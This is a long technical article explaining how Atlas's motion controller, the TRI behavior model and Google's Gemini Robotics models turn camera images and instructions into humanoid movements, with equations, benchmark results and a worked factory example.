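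Six of the equations describe the position and tilt of the body as a whole. No motor drives these directly, so **τ** is zero. Only contact, mostly at the feet, connects the body to the world, so the contact forces have to balance these equations. If they cannot, the movement is impossible and the controller has to find another one.

On the electric prototype, the same kind of controller translated an operator's movements in virtual reality into robot movements, according to Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing*. A policy from Toyota Research Institute's line of models, trained on recordings of these movements, then issued commands for the full body 30 times a second. The motors still have to make corrections in the 33 milliseconds between commands.

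### What practice in simulation adds

Predictive control works well when the model behaves like the real machine and engineers can express the goal as a quantity to minimize within set limits, as Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains for Spot. Neither condition holds well when Atlas hugs a refrigerator to its chest, because the refrigerator touches the arms, hands and torso at unpredictable points and may slip or shift. In February 2025, Boston Dynamics announced a plan to use reinforcement learning for such full-body contact.

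Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, making actions that earn a higher numerical reward more likely. Rodriguez and his colleagues started with a simple animation of Atlas lifting a small refrigerator. They rewarded the policy for staying close to the animation and keeping the refrigerator in place while the simulation pushed and pulled on it and the robot. They ran millions of hours of simulated practice in parallel on graphics processors. Engineers then tried the policy on the real robot, recorded what went wrong and trained the policy again.

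A policy trained in simulation can exploit quirks that do not exist in the real world. To prevent this, the team randomly varied the refrigerator's weight, floor friction and motor strength, a technique called domain randomization. A strategy that relied on exact values would not earn a good reward, so the policy had to adjust using proprioception, the robot's sense of its own position and load through its joints. Atlas's simplified body also helped, because two types of rotary actuator are easier to simulate accurately than many different ones.

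The team trained the policy with loads of 23 to 32 kg (50 to 70 pounds), and the real Atlas moved a refrigerator that weighed more than 45 kg, including its loose, unevenly distributed contents. This is good evidence that the policy adapts to weight rather than repeating one memorized movement. It is weaker evidence that Atlas can do factory work, because the team published no success rate and the policy could perform only one task. Training it also took longer than the one day the company is aiming for.

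Rodriguez and his colleagues also criticized the main alternative, policies trained on demonstrations. They wrote that these policies rely too much on cameras, make contact mostly with the fingers and handle mainly light objects. The criticism applies to any model that learns from images and teleoperation, so Google's models will need either to sense force well or to have a layer beneath them that does.

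### What motion control cannot do alone

Boston Dynamics said that DeepMind's models should give Atlas "greater cognitive capabilities". Rodriguez similarly distinguishes physical from reasoning intelligence in Koetsier's *Boston Dynamics*, an interview that presents AI as the main bottleneck for humanoids. The task of putting an engine cover into slot four of a rack illustrates the distinction.

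Motion control cannot identify an unfamiliar cover. The predictive controller needs an estimate of the object's mass and position, and the refrigerator policy was trained on refrigerators. In the company's 2024 demonstrations, a separate vision model located the parts and a specialized policy grasped them. Atlas can also read barcodes and radio tags, but these only identify the cover and don't show where to grip it when it lies upside down under another part.

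The controller cannot follow an instruction such as "put the black cover in slot four". Its cost function contains positions, speeds and forces, so other software has to turn the instruction into a target for the hand.

Motion control is very good at recovering from some errors. A shove or a slipping foot changes the robot's measured state, and the controller responds. But if a plastic clip breaks and the cover sits loosely in the slot, the controller has little to correct, because the robot is balanced and its hand has reached the target. According to The Robot Report, the 2024 prototype could use vision and force sensing to detect a failed insertion and try again. A second attempt helps if the cover is misaligned, but if a clip is broken, it would only push the damaged part back into the rack.

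## From Toyota Research Institute's behavior models to Google's

Before Google joined, Boston Dynamics had already started adding the abilities that motion control lacks. In October 2024 it began a research partnership with Toyota Research Institute (TRI), a subsidiary of the carmaker. TRI contributed its work on large behavior models (LBMs), its term for single networks trained on demonstrations of many manipulation tasks. Boston Dynamics supplied the electric Atlas and the software for teleoperating its whole body.

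The pairing was commercially odd, as Leggett (2024) pointed out in *Toyota, Boston Dynamics join forces in robotics*, because Toyota competes with Hyundai, which already owned most of Boston Dynamics. Both sides presented the partnership as research. Toyota Research Institute (2024) announced that Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics and Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who ran the institute's robotics research, would lead a joint team in Boston. The partners wanted to show that a large pretrained model lets a humanoid learn new whole-body skills quickly.

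In August 2025 the partners released a video of Atlas clearing a cart of parts for Spot robots. Atlas folded Spot's legs and put them on a shelf, pulled out a low bin for the face plates, then turned around and emptied another bin by the handful. It stepped, squatted and spread its feet as needed. Mid-task, researchers closed the lid of a box and slid the box across the floor, and Atlas had to adjust (Toyota Research Institute, 2025).

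Boston Dynamics explained in a technical post that a single network produced all these movements but received a new written prompt for each of the three stages. The video is therefore good evidence that the policy could carry out long stretches of varied work, but not that it could plan. The order of the stages, with the face plates after the legs, had to come from outside the network. Google's embodied reasoning model is supposed to do that planning.

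### From a demonstration to a movement

The training data came mostly from teleoperation. The operator's headset showed the view from Atlas's head cameras, so the operator and the policy had the same information. Otherwise, an operator who could see around a shelf would give the policy examples it could not copy from its own camera images.

In the first version of the system, trackers followed the operator's head, hands and chest. If the operator moved a hand 1 cm, so did Atlas. The operator could make the robot crouch or reach high but not take a step. Boston Dynamics then added trackers for the feet, and Atlas began to copy the operator's steps and stance. To reach into a tote on the floor, for example, an operator had to stand with feet wide apart and knees bent so that the robot's legs would not hit the tote.

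Staff reviewed the recordings, discarded poor ones, gave the operators feedback and added written labels. The team combined the Atlas recordings with simulation data, TRI's own collection of robot data, and recordings from a test stand with the same hardware and software as Atlas's upper body. The stand has 29 degrees of freedom, compared with 50 for the whole prototype. Because the two systems match, a demonstration of tying a rope on the stand can also help train the humanoid. Boston Dynamics did not publish how many hours of Atlas recordings it used.

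The finished network has 450 million parameters, the numbers set during training. It takes in images from a pair of stereo cameras at 30 frames per second, sensor readings of the robot's own position, and a written prompt. It outputs an action chunk of 48 steps covering 1.6 seconds. Atlas usually carries out the first 24 steps, or 0.8 seconds, and the network then predicts a new chunk from newer images.

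Each step contains positions for the finger joints, an angle for the neck, and a pose (a position and an orientation) for the torso, each hand and each foot. A pose takes at least six numbers, so five poses, 14 finger joints and the neck come to at least 45 numbers per step and 2,160 per chunk.

TRI wrote that the model "has direct control of the entire robot" and treats hands and feet almost identically. This was an advance over earlier humanoids with similar abilities, which typically had one system for walking and balance and another for the arms. The control is less direct than the quote suggests, because the policy sends its commands through the same interface as a human operator, and the predictive controller still computes how to get a foot to its target without the robot falling.

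The policy reacts much more slowly than the controller. If a part slips just after a new chunk begins, Atlas may take 0.8 seconds or more to respond.

Early versions of the policy could not cope with a dropped part or a closed lid. The team recorded operators recovering from these mishaps and retrained the network without changing the algorithm. Adding a behavior this way is much easier than writing code for it, but somebody has to think of the mishap and demonstrate a remedy. If nobody has shown the network how to handle a broken clip, there is little reason to expect it to respond sensibly.

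Atlas can also work faster than the human demonstrations it learned from. The network predicts when each action should happen, so engineers can shorten the intervals without retraining it. Boston Dynamics reported that policies ran 1.5 to 2 times faster without much loss of performance. The method has physical limits, since a dangling cable doesn't swing faster when the robot moves faster.

### How noise becomes a movement

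People demonstrate the same task in different ways, and a network that predicts movements has to handle that variation. Suppose a post stands between Atlas's hand and a bin. The hand passes 10 cm to the right of the post in half the demonstrations and 10 cm to the left in the other half. A network trained to make the smallest average error would move the hand down the middle, into the post.

Diffusion policies avoid this by learning to turn random numbers into one of the movements that people actually made. TRI helped to pioneer the method for robots. Its LBM team gives the training objective in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). In slightly simplified notation, it is

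*L*(θ) = ‖ε − ε̂(*o*, *l*, *A*ᵏ, *k*; θ)‖²

Here *A*ᵏ is a chunk from a real demonstration after the computer has added random noise ε to it, and *k* indicates how much. The network sees the noisy chunk, the observations *o* and the instruction *l*, and makes a guess ε̂ at the noise. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the squared error of the guess as small as possible. At work, the robot's computer starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes some of what the network identifies as noise:

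*A*ᵏ⁻¹ = α(*A*ᵏ − γ ε̂(*o*, *l*, *A*ᵏ, *k*; θ))

The numbers α and γ follow a fixed schedule that determines how much noise to remove at each stage. After the last stage, a usable chunk remains.

The Atlas network uses a close relative called flow matching. It learns which way to move the numbers, and in the textbook version it learns this from straight lines between noise and real movements. A point on such a line is

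*A*ₛ = (1 − *s*)ε + *sA*

where *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated chunk *A*). The direction along the line is always *A* − ε, so the objective is

*L*(θ) = ‖(*A* − ε) − *v*(*o*, *l*, *A*ₛ, *s*; θ)‖²

where *v* is the direction the network predicts.

In the example of the hand and the post, let *A* be a single number, the distance to the right at which the hand passes. If *A* is 10 cm in a demonstration and the random starting value is 2 cm, then a quarter of the way along, *A*ₛ is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 cm, and the correct direction is 10 − 2 = 8. If every operator had passed on the right, the trained network could start at 2 cm and reach 10 cm in four steps of 8 ÷ 4 = 2 cm, passing through 4, 6 and 8 cm.

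When there are demonstrations on both sides of the post, a noisy value could have come from either, so the network learns the average direction of all the lines through that point. Near the start, this average doesn't clearly favor either side. Later, a value of 6 cm is very unlikely to have come from a demonstration on the left, so the predicted direction is clearly to the right. A well-trained network therefore moves starting values above zero to the right of the post and values below zero to the left, and almost none end up in the middle.

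For Atlas, the network adjusts all 2,160 or more numbers in a chunk at once. This keeps the hands and feet consistent, so that a step to the left comes with a suitable reach. However, each chunk takes several runs of the network, which is a good reason to keep the network small.

### TRI's test of whether pretraining helps

Training one network on many tasks is worth the expense only if it beats training a small specialist for each task. The LBM team at TRI tested this on two robot arms at a table. It pretrained a diffusion model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, of which 545 came from TRI's own collection of 532 tasks and the rest from public robot data. The team then compared the pretrained model, the same model after finetuning (further training) on a single task, and a model trained from scratch on that task alone.

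Three of the eight tasks on real robots, such as putting a kiwi in the center of the table, were short and had been part of the pretraining. The other five were new and long. In one, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife from a crock and unsheathe it, cut the apple into halves and then slices, wipe the knife, sheathe it and put it back.

The person scoring each trial did not know which policy was running. The policies ran in random order from the same starting arrangement, which staff recreated by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. The team ran 50 trials on real robots for each combination of task, policy and condition, 1,800 in total, and more than 47,000 trials in simulation. Other staff rechecked about 27 percent of a larger set of real trials, and in 2.3 percent of cases they disagreed with the original scorer about whether the trial had succeeded.

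Few robotics studies test this carefully, even though chance strongly affects the results of small tests. A policy with a true success rate of 50% will usually succeed in 18 to 32 of 50 attempts, but it could easily succeed in three or seven of ten. TRI's LBM team warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

The finetuned models did better on average across the tasks than those trained from scratch, and they needed only a fifth to a third as much task data to reach the same performance. The difference was most striking in setting a breakfast table, which the model trained from scratch never completed. A pretrained model finetuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations got further through that task than the model trained from scratch did with all of them.

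Pretraining helped more when conditions changed. In simulation, the finetuned model was clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 with different lighting, colors and camera positions. This matters in a factory, where the light changes during the day and a supplier may switch to bins of another color.

Without finetuning, the pretrained model did worse than the specialist in three of eight comparisons on real robots and was statistically indistinguishable from it in the other five. The team attributed these results partly to poor language steering. The model processed instructions with a small text encoder that stayed fixed during training, and in simulation one variant often began a task that nobody had requested. The labels were also uneven. Each TRI recording had one human-written instruction and five paraphrases by ChatGPT, but the team used "do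 something useful" for public recordings that had no instruction.

The finetuned robot also did not move at all in 89 of 200 attempts at one simulated task, turning a cup upside down. The team later found a coding error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, though a smaller retest in simulation suggested that the error had, if anything, made the pretrained model look slightly worse. A more basic limitation is that the analysis does not account for chance variation in training, so a second training run with the same data might have given somewhat different results.

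The study is still much better evidence for the method than the Atlas video, which came without success rates, but it did not involve legs. The partners used some of the same data to train Atlas but have not published a comparable test of how much that saved.

More pretraining data improved the results steadily, with no sudden jump. If the same is true of Atlas, the data from the several hundred robots that Boston Dynamics plans to use for collection should improve it gradually.

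### What a Gemini-based model changes

Tedrake told the podcast Automated, in *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026), that an LBM is any model that takes in sequences of images and outputs actions. By that definition, a VLA is a type of LBM that engineers make by further training a finished vision-language model to control a robot. Google's models and the one on Atlas both learn from demonstrations. They differ mainly in how much the network has learned before that training.

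TRI's tabletop model started with CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP gave the model some ability to recognize objects such as a kiwi, but it had to learn almost everything else from robot data. Google starts with Gemini, which has learned far more before any training on robot data. Google did not publish the size of its first Gemini Robotics models, but a general model of this kind is almost certainly many times larger than the 450-million-parameter network on Atlas.

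Tedrake thinks that people who complain about the shortage of robot data overlook this head start. In his view, the data only has to build "a bridge" from the common sense already in a model to the movements of a particular robot. For example, he said that a Google video model would turn a photograph of his robot and a written request into a fairly convincing video of the robot doing a dexterous task, so the model must already understand a lot about the task.

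The argument is persuasive for choosing and arranging objects but weaker for handling them. A video of fingers tightening a nut can look right without showing how hard they press. A model that has learned mainly from pictures could easily rely on cameras in the way Rodriguez and his colleagues criticized. The Atlas LBM did not solve this either, and Boston Dynamics listed controlling grip force with touch feedback as a topic for future research.

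Gemini should help most with language. The Atlas policy responded to prompts for stages of work that operators had demonstrated. A model trained on a wide range of text is more likely to follow an instruction that wasn't used in training, such as "get the cover the next car needs", provided it also has the production order. The TRI team saw "promising early signs" that larger VLA prototypes overcame some of the language problems in its study, but had not yet tested this rigorously.

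Nobody has published a direct comparison of how much data the two approaches need on Atlas. TRI's three- to fivefold saving in data is relative to training from scratch, so a Gemini model would have to improve on the finetuned LBM to justify its extra size. Training both models on the same Atlas recordings and testing them blind, as TRI did, would settle the matter.

A larger model also needs more computing power, which affects where it can run. At two bytes per parameter, the Atlas network takes up about 0.9 gigabytes, small enough for an onboard computer, although Boston Dynamics has not said where it ran. Google's first Gemini Robotics VLA split the work between a large model in a data center and a small one on the robot. Google later added a version that runs entirely on the robot.

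Action chunks help a robot cope with a slow or distant model. Atlas normally uses only half of each 1.6-second chunk, so if the next chunk were late, it could in principle continue with the other half for 0.8 seconds. It would be acting on increasingly old images, which is acceptable while carrying a part down a clear aisle but risky while inserting one.

### A new partner, and an unannounced fate for the old one

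Boston Dynamics was planning to use VLAs before it announced the Google deal. The August 2025 post on its work with TRI listed "deploying VLM/VLA architectures" (VLM stands for vision-language model) among the next research directions, for longer tasks and more open-ended reasoning. In January, Rodriguez explained that his team needed a partner to establish new kinds of VLA.

Neither he nor his colleagues criticized TRI's models in their public remarks at the time. The stated reasons for working with Google were reliability, scale and the range of tasks and industries, which fit the evidence fairly well. The LBM work had produced a policy that could do long jobs, but it still needed good demonstrations of each job and a prompt for each stage. Playter wanted Atlas to learn hundreds of tasks, taking a day or two for each. TRI had experience in training language models, but Google could offer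 a leading general model and the team adapting it to robots.

The rivalry between Toyota and Hyundai may also have played a part. Hyundai might reasonably hesitate to let a Toyota subsidiary learn from recordings made inside its car plants. This is a guess, as neither company has given it as a reason.

Boston Dynamics (2026) did not mention TRI when it announced the Google partnership. Crowe wrote the same day that the company's work with TRI and with Raibert's Robotics and AI Institute might change. Its work with the institute shows that one AI partner need not exclude another. In February 2025, less than four months after joining forces with TRI, Boston Dynamics agreed to build a shared system with the institute for reinforcement learning on Atlas (Boston Dynamics, 2025), and the LBM project continued alongside it.

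Tedrake has since left TRI. By March 2026 he had founded a start-up to use LBMs in industry, according to The Robot Report's *Russ Tedrake to unveil stealth AI startup at Robotics Summit* (2026). The collaboration lost one of its two leaders within months of the Google deal, though there is no evidence that the deal caused him to leave.

TRI seems to have continued its own LBM research without him. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) appeared in February, and its acknowledgments list several people whom Boston Dynamics had credited for the Atlas work, including Aykut Onol and Phoebe Horgan. Toyota has also remained interested in factory robots since the January announcement. Walden Robotics, a Toyota spin-out, launched in July with $300 million and a wheeled humanoid, according to Popa (2026) in *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and no legs*.

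It is unclear whether TRI still works on Atlas. By early December 2026, no statement that the collaboration had ended or been renewed had been found, nor had any new joint results. It may have ended without an announcement, or the two teams may still be working together without publishing.

Much of what the collaboration built could be useful to Google in either case. The teleoperation system can record demonstrations for any network to learn from, and a Gemini model that outputs poses for the hands and feet could send them to the motion controller through the same interface. The existing recordings would be harder to reuse because they come from the prototype and its old grippers. The terms on which Boston Dynamics may share jointly collected data with another AI developer are also not public.

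## How Gemini Robotics turns camera images and instructions into movement

The Atlas policy that Boston Dynamics developed with TRI needed a new written prompt for each stage of a job. In Google's system, the embodied reasoning (ER) model writes such prompts for the vision-language-action (VLA) model. Google explained much of how versions 1 and 1.5, both from 2025, work in technical reports. It has disclosed much less about versions 2 (July 2026) and 2.5 (November 2026), which matter most for Atlas because they control a humanoid's legs as well as its arms.

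### How the two models divide the work

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan, Ainslie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the ER model and the VLA divide the work. The ER model receives the user's request and a view of the scene, breaks the request into steps and sends the first step to the VLA as an ordinary sentence. It then monitors the robot, determines when the step is complete and sends the next one. To pack a suitcase for a trip to London, the ER model could look up the weather forecast, choose suitable clothes and send the VLA only the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".

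The ER model uses the VLA as a tool, just as it uses web search. Developers can give it other tools, such as a navigation program or a function they wrote themselves (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). Google also tested ER 2 with a person operating the robot remotely in place of the VLA. A skilled operator makes few mistakes with the movements, so most of the remaining failures must come from the planning.

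Since the two models communicate in sentences, developers can replace one and keep the other. The ER model could in principle send prompts to the policy that Boston Dynamics already has on Atlas. But a short instruction like "Pick up the cover" doesn't specify how hard to grip or which edge bends, so the VLA has to infer these details from the images and its training.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also tested whether the planner and the VLA are both necessary. On eight long tasks, the VLA alone did clearly worse than the two together, which they attributed to the VLA being smaller and optimized mainly for producing actions. Using a general Gemini model as the planner was not good enough either, because bad plans and wrong instructions caused more than half of the failures.

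The ER model produces text, including coordinates. In its technical report on the first version, Google DeepMind described how the model, when asked where to grasp a banana, gives two numbers for a point in the image and a third for the angle of the gripper. Mistakes at this stage affect every later step. When Google showed version 1.5 a picture of garden and workshop tools, it missed the scissors and pointed to a wheelbarrow that was not there. Version 1.6, from April 2026, got both right, according to Google DeepMind (2026). In a factory, such errors would make the robot leave a part in the bin or reach for one that doesn't exist.

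The planner also has to recognize quickly when a step is finished, because a correct answer about an image from two seconds ago may no longer be true. ER 2 therefore takes in continuous video and sorts each moment into one of five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If progress drops from the fourth band to the first, the robot can repeat the failed step without restarting the whole job. ER 2 can also work out the next step during the current one, so the robot doesn't have to stop between steps.

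### A large network in the data center and a small one on the robot

A one-second delay does little harm in a planner, but it would make a vision-language-action (VLA) model nearly useless. Large vision-language models often take seconds to respond and need special hardware that may not fit in a robot. Google DeepMind addressed this in the first version by splitting the VLA into two parts.

The larger part, the backbone, runs in a data center. It is a distilled version of the ER model, a smaller network that Google trained to imitate that model. Google reduced its response time from seconds to less than 160 milliseconds. The smaller part, the action decoder, runs on the robot's own computer and converts the backbone's output into movements. Going from camera image to action chunk takes about 250 milliseconds, and the robot carries out 50 movements a second.

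These two figures explain why the model has to predict chunks:

time per movement: 1 s ÷ 50 = 20 ms

movements during the delay: 250 ms ÷ 20 ms = 12.5

If the robot requested one movement at a time and waited for each, it would make four movements a second instead of 50. To keep the robot moving, each chunk of movements has to last until the next chunk arrives, which takes at least 13 movements with one request at a time. The real minimum is probably about twice that. If a chunk begins at the moment the camera took the image, its first 12 movements are out of date when it arrives, and the robot needs another 13 to cover the wait for the next chunk.

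Google DeepMind did not give the chunk length in its description of the model. It wrote that the decoder "compensates for the latency of the backbone" but did not explain how. The decoder may do this by combining the backbone's slightly old output with newer readings from the robot's joints.

A hand moving at half a meter per second travels 12.5 cm in 250 milliseconds. That delay is no problem when the bin stands still, but it is too long to catch a part as it slips. The first Gemini VLA could still probably react sooner than the policy on Atlas, which normally follows each chunk for 0.8 seconds, even though the Gemini model is far larger and runs farther from the robot. How much sooner depends on how many movements the robot makes before it switches to a newer chunk, and on whether the factory's network is as good as the one in Google's laboratory.

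### What the first version learned from

Google collected movement data with a fleet of ALOHA 2 tabletop robots. Over 12 months, operators recorded thousands of hours of demonstrations covering thousands of tasks. Google mixed these recordings with web documents, code, pictures, audio, video, and questions about images. The mixture probably keeps the network from losing its general knowledge while it learns to move robot arms.

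Robotics companies usually trained a model on one task at a time. In Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, Parada said her team chose "broad task learning" instead and expected the ability to generalize to emerge with time. The technical report includes a test of this choice. Researchers collected between 2,000 and 5,000 demonstrations of each of six difficult tasks, such as folding a paper fox. The broadly trained model became good at most of the tasks after further training on these demonstrations, but the same network trained only on the demonstrations never completed any of the tasks. TRI found the same pattern in its breakfast-table task.

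Easier tasks needed much less training data. On seven of eight short tasks, the model succeeded more than half the time after training on at most 100 demonstrations, and an operator could record 100 in 15 minutes to an hour. If these figures carried over to Atlas, Playter's goal of training a new task in a day or two would be realistic. However, the team took the short tasks from longer ones it had chosen for ALOHA, the robot that supplied nearly all the training data.

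### Writing before moving

Version 1.5, released in September 2025, can write down what it is about to do before it does it. Google calls this "thinking". The model puts the text into its own input and then predicts the movements. If *z* is the written text, *A* the action chunk, *o* the camera images and *l* the instruction, the model splits one hard prediction into two easier ones:

p(*z*, *A* | *o*, *l*) = p(*z* | *o*, *l*) × p(*A* | *o*, *l*, *z*)

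The first factor is the probability of the text, given the images and the instruction. Gemini already describes scenes and sensible next steps well. The second factor is the probability of the movements, given that text as well. It is easier to learn because "move the gripper to the left" allows far fewer movements than "sort the clothes by color".

Abdolmaleki and colleagues published an example in which an Apollo humanoid packs objects into a white bag. The model's text has two levels, the next step (such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand) and the motion (such as "left arm moves forward"). Once the hand holds the ball, the text changes to putting it in the bag, without a signal from a separate program that the ball is secure. Later, a water bottle slips out of the right hand and lands near the left, and the next line of text is about picking it up with the left hand.

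A special variant of the first Gemini Robotics model used an earlier form of this method. Google relabeled the training data with the paths the robot's hands would take over the next second, and the variant predicted such a path before predicting the movements. These paths are more precise than sentences but harder for people to read.

The text could help factory engineers work out why a robot did something odd. If the robot wrongly reached for a gray cover and the text also mentions a gray cover, the mistake lies in recognition or in the instruction. But the text doesn't fully explain the robot's movements, because they also depend directly on the images and might not match the text.

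Google disclosed the principle, several examples and a comparison with the text switched on and off. The main part of the technical report doesn't explain where the training examples for this kind of text came from or how much delay the writing adds. An engineer would need to know the delay before using this method for a fast job.

### Motion transfer between robot bodies

Gemini Robotics 1.5 was also the first version to control several kinds of robot with one set of parameters. Its predecessor needed further training for each new robot, which produced a model specialized for that robot. Version 1.5 was trained on data from ALOHA, Apollo and a pair of industrial Franka arms, and it could control all three without further training.

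Google attributes this partly to a method it calls motion transfer, which is meant to let a skill that operators recorded on one robot work on another. ALOHA has grippers and Apollo has five-fingered hands, so copying joint positions from one to the other would not work. The model has to learn what the two robots' movements have in common, such as the hand approaching an object, closing on it and lifting.

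To measure the effect, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained three variants of the model. One learned from a single type of robot, another from all three types in the ordinary way, and the last from all three types with motion transfer. They then gave each robot tasks that operators had recorded only on a different one. The outcome depended on how much data the robot already had:

- ALOHA had plenty of data. Recordings from other robots did little by themselves, but motion transfer made them useful.
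- The Franka arms had a moderate amount. The other robots' recordings helped, and motion transfer added to the benefit.
- Apollo had little data and gained the most from the other robots' recordings, but motion transfer had a smaller effect. The team suggested that the method may work less well when the bodies are very different.

At the launch, Google DeepMind (2025) presented the transfer as a breakthrough that works "without needing to specialize the model to each new embodiment". The Apollo result is a reason for more caution with humanoids. Like Apollo, Atlas will start with little Gemini training data, and it differs even more from a tabletop robot because its joints can turn all the way around. Recordings from other robots should therefore help Atlas, but perhaps more by providing extra examples than through motion transfer itself. Apollo's recordings may be the most useful ones for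 Atlas, which would be awkward because the two robots' manufacturers compete.

The main part of the technical report doesn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce motion transfer. It describes the method as a new architecture and training recipe that aligns the robots and extracts what they share. It doesn't give a training objective, as TRI did for its diffusion model, or explain how the network represents a movement independently of a particular body. The comparison above is still good evidence that the method does something useful.

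### Versions 2 and 2.5 include the legs

Parada illustrated version 2's whole-body control by describing how Apollo 2 responded to the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and placed it in the bin. She acknowledged that the robots still need to get faster. Version 2 also controls hands with 22 degrees of freedom each, compared with 13 in Atlas's new hand.

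According to Google's product page for version 2.5, the model also "dynamically balances a robot's centre of gravity" so that the robot can step, squat and bend while reaching. This could mean that the VLA sets a target for every leg joint and keeps the robot upright by itself, or that it chooses where the feet and torso should go while a faster controller handles balance, as on Atlas today.

Some simple physics favors a faster layer of some kind. Treat the robot as a stiff body whose mass sits at a height *h* above the ankles. If it leans by a small angle θ and nothing corrects it, gravity increases the lean according to

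θ̈ = (*g*/*h*) θ

and the lean soon grows in proportion to e^(*t*√(*g*/*h*)). With *h* = 1 m and a delay of *t* = 0.25 s, the factor is e^0.78, or about 2.2. A robot that had to wait for a data center as long as the first version did would find its lean more than doubled before the first correction came. Version 2 may well be quicker, but balance corrections almost certainly come from software on the robot. For Boston Dynamics, that would be the convenient answer, because its motion controller already accepts targets for the hands and feet.

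Google used another of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, to help train version 2.5 in November. Argon builds a virtual copy of a real workplace from images and generates thousands of different practice runs in it. Google combines these with real demonstrations. Argon also watches videos of failed attempts, infers the likely causes and tests possible remedies in simulation and on real robots, according to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The new VLA can also adjust a robot's movements during work to avoid hazards.

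Automatic diagnosis could save Boston Dynamics a lot of work, because its engineers had to notice for themselves that Atlas couldn't handle a closed lid and then record people handling one. Simulating a workplace from images probably helps less with tasks that depend on touch.

### Models that run on the robot

Google also offers On-Device models, smaller VLAs that run entirely on the robot, so that it can keep working when the connection to a data center fails. The first needed a separate set of parameters for each kind of robot. On-Device 2, from July 2026, handles several kinds with one set and uses motion transfer.

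It can also learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Parada showed it working on robots from Dexmate and Trossen and on the SO101, which differ greatly in shape and sensors. At the pace of the first version's demonstrations, an operator would need between half an hour and two hours to record 200 examples, so the claim of a few hours is plausible. Parada did not specify whether the 200 examples cover one task or everything the new robot can do, but one task is more likely.

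Google promises on its product page that the model family can adapt to "any bi-arm robot" in a few hours. Atlas has two arms, but the robots in the July demonstration didn't have to stay upright on two legs. A pilot with Mercedes-Benz gives a better idea of what a humanoid needs in a factory. Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, said that version 2.5 improved considerably after a few weeks of additional training for a parts job and lost little performance on the real production line. A few weeks is fast for factory automation, but much longer than the day or two Playter has in mind.

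Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind have not disclosed whether Atlas would use an On-Device model, the larger VLA or both. A plant manager would probably prefer to run the model on the robot, if it is good enough, because then a network fault would not stop a row of robots at once.

### One engine cover from bin to rack

The Mercedes pilot involved almost the same job that Hyundai has planned for Atlas. At plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apollo 2 took metal brackets from a bulk bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news portal, says the ER model tracked the overall job and version 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. It doesn't mention the legs, so the pilot is not evidence that the VLA can walk a humanoid around a factory.

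The sequence below uses the engine cover for slot four as an example of how the parts of the system would work together on such a job. It is a reconstruction based on abilities Google has documented on other robots, and it uses the first version's timings.

A supervisor gives the instruction "put the next car's engine cover in its slot". The ER model calls a function to look up the production order, which specifies a black cover for slot four. The model then finds a black cover in the camera image, checks that the slot is empty and sends the VLA the first step, "pick up the black cover from the bin".

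The VLA receives the sentence and the current images. It writes a line about moving the right hand down toward the cover, and the decoder then produces the first chunk. If reaching into the bin takes three seconds, the robot makes 150 movements from about 12 successive predictions. If the cover slides when the fingers touch it, the next prediction starts from an image of the cover's new position.

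The ER model detects that the cover has left the bin and sends the second step, "put the black cover in slot four". On the way to the rack, the cover slips out of the hand and lands on a shelf to the robot's left. For the first quarter of a second, the hand keeps moving as if it still held the cover. The balance controller reacts earlier because the joint sensors register the missing weight.

After that, the VLA may be able to recover without help. Its next images show an empty hand and a cover on the shelf, and the text can change to "pick up the black cover with the left hand", much as it did when Apollo dropped the bottle. Google published that recovery as a single example, which shows that the model can recover this way but not that it usually does.

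If the cover falls out of view, the VLA has nothing to reach for and needs a new instruction from the planner. The planner's estimate of progress drops, and it can send the VLA an instruction to look on the floor or take another cover from the bin. This takes longer. In Google's tests, ER 2 placed key moments in a video within about one second on average, and the robot makes 50 movements in one second. The robot might well push an empty hand into slot four before the new instruction arrives.

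When a cover is in the slot, the ER model compares several camera views, because the robot's hand may hide the slot from one of them. This check could miss a broken clip, since a loose cover can look like a firmly attached one. To guard against this, the plant could add a sentence to the planner's instructions telling it to set aside any part that has fallen. The policy from the TRI collaboration would have needed new demonstrations to learn this rule. For a factory with hundreds of jobs and many exceptions, the ability to add rules in writing may be the biggest practical advantage of Google's approach.

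### What Google has not published about the newest versions

On the day it released ER 2, Google DeepMind published a model card, a short document about the model's data, uses and limits. For its risk analysis, the card refers to the work on version 1.5. The July announcement also links to a technical report about safety.

Google's announcement of version 2 and its product pages for version 2.5 describe what the VLAs can do but explain little about how they work. They give no figures for the size of the networks, the delay between image and movement, the number of movements per second or the length of a chunk, and they don't specify whether the larger VLA is still divided between a data center and the robot. The figures of 250 milliseconds and 50 movements a second therefore apply to the first version, and the newest one could be considerably better.

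Google also hasn't disclosed the amount of whole-body training data. For the first version, it reported thousands of hours on ALOHA. A comparable figure for Apollo 2 would let outsiders roughly estimate how long several hundred Atlas robots would have to collect data before Gemini could control one reliably.

The most important gap for Atlas is touch. The model card for version 1.5 lists text and images as inputs and does not mention force or pressure. Rodriguez and his colleagues had criticized this dependence on cameras. If version 2.5 can't use readings from the pressure sensors in Atlas's new hand, lower-level software will have to control the grip, or the two companies will have to build a model that can use them. Their plan to develop new models together allows for that.

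## How well Gemini Robotics performs in tests

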